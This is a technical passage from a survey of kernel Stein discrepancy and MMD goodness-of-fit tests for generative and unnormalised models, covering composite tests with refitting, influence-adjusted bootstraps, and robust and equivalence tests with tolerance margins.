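Whether KSD can detect such a bridge depends on whose score it uses. Let the true distribution have equal peaks at −5 and 5 with unit variance, and let the flow put 10% of its probability in a false normal peak at zero. With a Gaussian kernel of length-scale 1 and 1,000 points in each sample, the results are:

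| Comparison | Squared discrepancy | In null standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| KSD: real data, score of the flow | 0.0002 | 0.2 |
| KSD: draws from the flow, score of the true density | 0.045 | 43 |
| MMD: real data, draws from the flow | 0.0085 | 8 |

When only data are available, KSD is nearly useless for finding this fault, because real data almost never fall in the gap between the peaks, where the flow's score is wrong. When theory supplies the target density, KSD can be computed on the flow's draws instead. Some of these fall in the gap, where the true density slopes steeply towards the peaks, so KSD detects the fault very well.

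### What to compute for each kind of model

KSD on held-out data, with an inverse multi-quadric kernel and many length-scales, is a good first test for an energy-based model. With tens of thousands of points, a learned critic takes less computation than evaluating KSD over all pairs and gives a more informative ranking. Neither method detects wrong mode weights, so it is worth running long Markov chains from several starting points and comparing how often they visit each kind of data. MMD on samples from the chains is meaningful only if the chains agree.

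Held-out likelihood is the natural way to rank versions of a flow fitted to data. The chosen version also needs an MMD test on features, using fresh draws from the flow, to catch bad samples that likelihood and KSD miss. If the flow samples a known target, KSD on its draws complements effective sample size, and long-distance observables need separate checks. A short, trusted simulation started from several different states can help reveal modes that the flow misses.

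For a generator without a density, a permutation MMD test on learned features is the simplest sound choice. Using about eight times as many draws as data points gives most of the available precision. If the sample is large, the test will probably reject every generator, so a relative test or a test of whether the error is below a stated tolerance is more useful.

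## Fitted models and models that are only approximately right (2021 onwards)

The KSD tests of 2016 left open how to set the threshold when the analyst has fitted the model to the same data. They also test whether the model is exactly right, which few analysts expect it to be.

### How fitting changes the threshold

Take the family of normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean m. The score is m − x, so replacing the true mean m_0 with the sample mean m̂ adds m̂ − m_0 to the score at every data point. The V-statistic V is the squared length of the average of the vectors ξ_p(x_i), and after fitting this average becomes

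(1/n) Σ_i ξ_p(x_i) + (m̂ − m_0) · (1/n) Σ_i k(·, x_i),

where p is the member of the family with the true mean. The two terms partly cancel, because the fitted mean absorbs the part of the sampling error that looks like a shift. With a Gaussian kernel of length-scale 1 and data from the family, the average of nV falls from 2 to 1.42, and its 95% quantile falls from about 4.9 to about 3.7. A random-sign bootstrap that treats m̂ as fixed in advance still gives a threshold near 4.9. The test then rejects a correct family in about 1.5% of samples instead of 5%, and loses power against wrong ones.

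Fitting on a separate sample of the same size instead makes the test reject correct families too often, because nothing cancels and the average of nV rises to 2.58.

### Refitting the model in every repetition

A composite test asks whether any member of a family fits. Key, Gretton and colleagues (2021), in *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels*, built such tests for MMD and KSD. Their statistic is n times the smallest squared discrepancy between the data and any member of the family. For MMD, they proved that the random-sign bootstrap rejects a correct family less often than the stated level, because the best-fitting member is always at least as close to the data as the true one. They therefore recommend a parametric bootstrap for small samples:

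1. Fit the parameters to the data and compute the statistic.
2. Draw n new points from the fitted model.
3. Fit the parameters again, to the new points, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Reject the family if the original statistic exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the recomputed ones.

Each repetition of the parametric bootstrap includes its own fitting error, so the threshold accounts for that error. Key and colleagues proved this for MMD in large samples and found the same behaviour for KSD in simulations. When they tested whether data were normal with any mean and variance, the KSD test's false rejection rate settled at the intended 5% with the parametric bootstrap and stayed below 5% with the random-sign version. With 50 points from Student's t distributions, the parametric version did nearly as well as specialised tests of normality, and it matched them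 when it used a better length-scale than the median.

They also used the KSD test to choose the number of basis functions in an unnormalised density model for the velocities of 82 galaxies. The test rejected models with one, two or three basis functions but not those with four, five or 25. The model with 25 put visibly too much weight on the left-hand mode, an error that KSD is poorly suited to detect.

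The parametric bootstrap takes a lot of computation for an unnormalised model, because every repetition needs a new Markov chain as well as a new fit. A failed optimisation can also cause a rejection, so Key and colleagues describe their method as a test of both the model and the estimator.

In *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy and a bootstrap*, Brück, Reimoser and Baier (2025) derived the missing large-sample distribution of the KSD statistic, which is the usual weighted sum of chi-square variables plus terms from the estimation error. They also showed that the random-sign bootstrap does not reproduce this distribution. Their own bootstrap resamples the data with replacement, so it needs no draws from the model, but it still refits the parameters for each resample.

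### One fit and no model draws

Huang and Niu also removed the refitting in *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy*, first posted in December 2025. Their method uses the influence function, which describes how much each data point moves the estimate. For the sample mean, the influence of x_i is x_i − m_0, and the error m̂ − m_0 is the average of these influences. The method can therefore divide the extra term in the fitted statistic among the data points.

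In general, let η be the parameters, η̂ their estimate, s_η the model's score and I_i the estimated influence of x_i on η̂. The adjusted vector for x_i is

Ψ_i = ξ_η̂(x_i) + (1/n) Σ_l [∇_η s_η̂(x_l) I_i] k(·, x_l).

The second term is the change in the average Stein vector caused by x_i through the fit. For the normal family, ∇_η s_η is 1 and the term is (x_i − m̂) · (1/n) Σ_l k(·, x_l). The test then takes four steps:

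1. Fit the model once and compute V at the fitted parameters.
2. Compute the n × n matrix of inner products ⟨Ψ_i, Ψ_j⟩.
3. Draw random weights with mean zero and variance one, subtract their average, and compute (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ⟨Ψ_i, Ψ_j⟩. Repeat this many times.
4. Reject the family if V exceeds the 1 − α quantile of these values.

Huang and Niu proved that the test has the right level in large samples for any estimator whose error is approximately an average of each data point's influence. Under standard conditions, this includes maximum likelihood and score matching. In tests of normality with 100 points, the adjusted test rejected correct families in 4.7% to 7.0% of samples, while the unadjusted bootstrap test rejected them in 1% or fewer. Against one mixture of normals, the adjusted test had a power of 52%, compared with 9% for the unadjusted test.

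Their Boltzmann machine had 30 visible and six hidden units. The direction of each hidden unit's effect was known, but its strength was not. They estimated the six strengths by score matching, which requires numerical optimisation, and used 300 data points and 200 bootstrap repetitions.

| | Influence-adjusted test | Test of Brück and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per dataset | 0.029 seconds | 1.24 seconds |
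| Correct family rejected, at a 5% level | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Power against the heaviest-tailed noise | 78.0% | 90.7% |

The adjusted test was 43 times faster, but the other test was better at detecting heavy-tailed noise in the visible units. The two had similar power when the directions were wrong or the model lacked a seventh hidden unit. Both rejected the correct family much less than 5% of the time, so 300 points in 30 dimensions were too few for the large-sample theory to be accurate.

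The rival test's level was less stable in other experiments. It rejected correct families in about 12% of samples for an unnormalised density model in two and three dimensions, and in 1% for an eight-dimensional model with interactions between pairs of variables. The adjusted test's rejection rate stayed between 4.7% and 6.2% in these cases.

The two tests also disagreed on real data. Huang and Niu tested models of ten proteins in 240 lung tumours. With interactions limited to 18 pairs of proteins, the adjusted test rejected all three candidate models and the other test rejected none. With all 45 pairs allowed, neither test rejected the two models with interactions after correction for multiple testing. Those models have 145 and 190 parameters, and Huang and Niu warn that with so few tumours, the failure to reject them is not evidence that either is adequate.

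### Allowing for a margin of error

No model is exactly right, so statisticians have long proposed testing whether a model is close enough. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) traces the idea of a tolerance zone around the null hypothesis to Hodges and Lehmann in 1954. With KSD, the zone contains every data distribution whose discrepancy from the model is at most a margin θ.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
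|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | KSD(q, p) = 0 | The model is not exactly right |
| Robust | KSD(q, p) ≤ θ | The error is larger than θ |
| Equivalence | KSD(q, p) ≥ θ | The error is smaller than θ |

Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, introduced the robust KSD test, and Liu and Gandy followed with equivalence tests in March 2026. Both groups derive their thresholds from the same inequality. KSD is an MMD with kernel h_p, and MMD is a distance between mean embeddings, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Writing q_n for the sample, this gives

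KSD(q, p) ≤ MMD(q, q_n; h_p) + KSD(q_n, p).

The same argument with q and q_n exchanged gives

KSD(q_n, p) ≤ MMD(q, q_n; h_p) + KSD(q, p).

The MMD term is the sampling error. It depends on the unknown q, but the multinomial bootstrap from the first KSD tests can approximate its distribution. The bootstrap weights sum to zero, so any shared mean of the vectors ξ_p(x_i) cancels, and the bootstrap values reflect only the sampling error even if the model is wrong. Let γ be the 1 − α quantile of the square roots of these values, with the i = j terms included.

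If KSD(q, p) is at most θ, the second inequality shows that KSD(q_n, p) can exceed θ + γ only if the sampling error exceeds γ, which happens with probability about α. The robust test therefore rejects when

KSD(q_n, p) > θ + γ.

If KSD(q, p) is at least θ, the first inequality shows that KSD(q_n, p) can fall below θ − γ only if the sampling error exceeds γ. The equivalence test therefore rejects, and concludes that the model is close, when

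KSD(q_n, p) < θ − γ.

Suppose the model is N(0, 1), the kernel is Gaussian with length-scale 1, and the analyst will tolerate an error as large as a shift of 0.5 in the mean. Then θ is 0.38. With 100 data points, γ is about 0.22, so the robust test rejects the model if the estimated discrepancy is above 0.60, and the equivalence test declares the model close if it is below 0.16. Between those values the result is inconclusive. Even if the model is exactly right, the equivalence test declares it close only about 70% of the time.

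### Outliers and the robust test

Liu and Briol were particularly concerned with contaminated data, in which a share ε of the points comes from some other distribution r:

q = (1 − ε)p + εr.

If the model's score is unbounded, as it is for a normal model, a few outliers can make the ordinary test reject. A group of m outliers at a distant point z adds about m² h_p(z, z)/n² to the V-statistic, but only about m h_p(z, z)/n² to a typical bootstrap value. Liu and Briol proved that, with the usual kernels, some contamination of this kind makes the rejection rate tend to one whenever the expected number of outliers grows with n, even if their share of the data tends to zero.

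Part of the remedy is a tilted kernel, w(x)k(x, y)w(y), which keeps the Stein kernel bounded in the same way as the kernels of Barp and colleagues. The ordinary test then tolerates contamination if the contaminated share of the data shrinks faster than 1/√n. If that share stays fixed as n grows, the test still eventually rejects, so it also needs a margin.

For contamination, the margin has a simple formula. Functions of the form T_p g have average zero under p, so only the contaminated share contributes, and KSD(q, p) = ε KSD(r, p). The largest possible KSD(r, p) is √τ, where τ is the maximum of h_p(x, x). To tolerate a share of up to ε_0, whatever the outliers look like, the analyst sets

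θ = ε_0 √τ.

No smaller margin covers every such contamination. Liu and Briol approximate τ by the largest value of h_p(x_i, x_i) in the data, which avoids searching the whole space.

They tried the test on a Boltzmann machine with 50 visible and ten hidden units. They drew 500 points from it and replaced some with outliers clustered around the origin, where the model's density was low. With a tolerance of 10%, the robust test rejected in fewer than 5% of trials when outliers made up at most 10% of the data. As their share rose further, its power approached one. The ordinary test, with or without a tilted kernel, rejected too often within the tolerated range. The robust test took 0.84 seconds on average, compared with 58.4 seconds to generate the data by Gibbs sampling, so an MMD test that needed fresh model draws would have taken far longer.

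The robust test is often more conservative than necessary. With a normal model and a tolerance of 5%, it almost never rejected data that contained 5% outliers at a single point, because the margin has to cover the worst possible contamination. Two existing robust MMD tests were even more conservative.

A margin also makes it easier to fit the model on separate data, since a small error in the parameters can fall within the margin. Liu and Briol did this with the galaxy velocities, fitting a density model to one half of the data with an outlier-resistant method and testing it on the other. After they added outliers to both halves, the ordinary test rejected the model more often as they moved the outliers further away, though the fit had barely changed. The robust test, with a tolerance of 20%, kept its level but had less power than the ordinary test when they deliberately changed one of the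 fitted parameters.

### Evidence that a model is close

The bootstrap equivalence test is conservative because the bound from the triangle inequality includes the full length of the sampling error, whatever its direction. When KSD(q, p) equals θ, most of that error is nearly perpendicular to the true discrepancy and hardly changes the estimate. In the example with a margin of 0.38, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.085. A false conclusion of closeness would require the estimate to fall about 2.6 standard deviations below θ, which happens in well under 1% of samples.

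Liu and Gandy also propose a more powerful test based on the normal approximation. It concludes that the model is close at the 5% level when

√n (KSD²(q_n, p) − θ²)/σ̂ < −1.645,

where σ̂ estimates the standard deviation in the large-sample limit for a wrong model. That limit ignores a remainder of order 1/n, which matters when θ is small. With 100 points in the example, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.015, while θ² for a mean shift of 0.1 is only 0.006. The estimate σ̂ adds to the problem, because it tends to be small in the same samples that happen to look close to the model. The test then declares closeness too often.

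Their simulations with normal distributions showed this trade-off. When the true discrepancy equalled the margin for a mean shift of 0.3, the normal version falsely declared closeness too often, even with moderately large samples. The bootstrap version kept its level but had less power.

The MMD version needs two bootstraps, because both the data and the model draws have sampling error. With p_m for the sample of m model draws,

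MMD(q, p) ≤ MMD(q, q_n) + MMD(q_n, p_m) + MMD(p_m, p).

The threshold is θ minus the 1 − α quantile of the sum of the two sampling errors.

Liu and Gandy tested the KSD version on a Boltzmann machine with 50 visible and 10 hidden units, using 500 points from Gibbs sampling. They added noise to the vector b, which shifts the visible units. They set the margin to give the bootstrap test at least 80% power if the model were exactly right. Its actual power was slightly higher, and the normal version's was 100%. Both tests kept their false rejection rate within the chosen level. The experiment is fairly easy for KSD because changing b alters the score by the same amount at every point, so the differences cannot cancel.

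For the MMD tests, the model was the distribution of handwritten 1s in MNIST and the data were a mixture of 1s and 3s. The normal version declared closeness too often when the discrepancy was at or above the margin, which Liu and Gandy attribute to a poor normal approximation in 784 dimensions. The bootstrap version kept its level, and its power was close to 100% when the data contained only 1s.

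An equivalence test also misses differences that its discrepancy barely detects, with worse consequences than for an ordinary test. In the earlier example with modes at −5 and 5 and reversed weights, KSD is so small that, with enough data, the test would accept the model as close at any practical margin. Liu and Briol found the corresponding failure in the robust test, which stopped rejecting mixtures with wrong weights as the modes moved apart.

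### Choosing the margin

A larger margin lets a robust test tolerate more misspecification but reduces its power. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) derives the best possible trade-off between tolerance and power for several standard statistical models. The analyst still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the margin from the power of the equivalence test. Suppose the analyst wants a probability of at least 1 − β of declaring closeness whenever the true KSD is at most θ′. By the triangle inequality, it is enough to set

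θ = θ′ + γ_{1−α} + γ_{1−β},

where the last two terms are quantiles of the sampling error. This is the rule behind the Boltzmann machine and MNIST experiments, with θ′ = 0 and β = 0.2.

The rule ensures that the test can succeed, but it ties the meaning of "close" to the sample size. In the normal example, it gives a margin of θ = 0.40 with 100 points, equivalent to a mean shift of 0.52. With 10,000 points, the margin is 0.04, or a shift of 0.05. The same model could therefore count as close with a small sample but not with a larger one. The rule is better suited to planning a study, where it shows whether the sample is large enough for a margin chosen on other grounds.

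Those other grounds are hard to express in KSD because it has no natural unit. If the length-scale is the median distance between data points, the same θ even defines a different null hypothesis for each dataset. *On approximate validation of models* (2019) instead measures fit by the Kolmogorov distance, the statistic of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is easy to interpret because it is a difference in probability. Z. Liu and Gandy list a more intuitive interpretation of their margin as an open problem, and point to drug trials, where explicit biological criteria often define equivalence.

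The contamination formula converts a percentage of bad data into a KSD margin. Liu and Briol have a similar rule for densities. If the integral of |q(x) − p(x)| is at most δ_0, then KSD is at most δ_0 √τ. Neither rule works in reverse, because other kinds of error can also keep KSD within the margin. For example, take the model N(0, 1), the Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1 and the weight w(x) = (1 + x²)^(−1/2). A tolerance of 5% contamination then gives θ = 0.064, which also allows a shift of about 0.1 in the mean of all the data. An analyst who would accept the outliers but not the shift needs a separate test of the mean.
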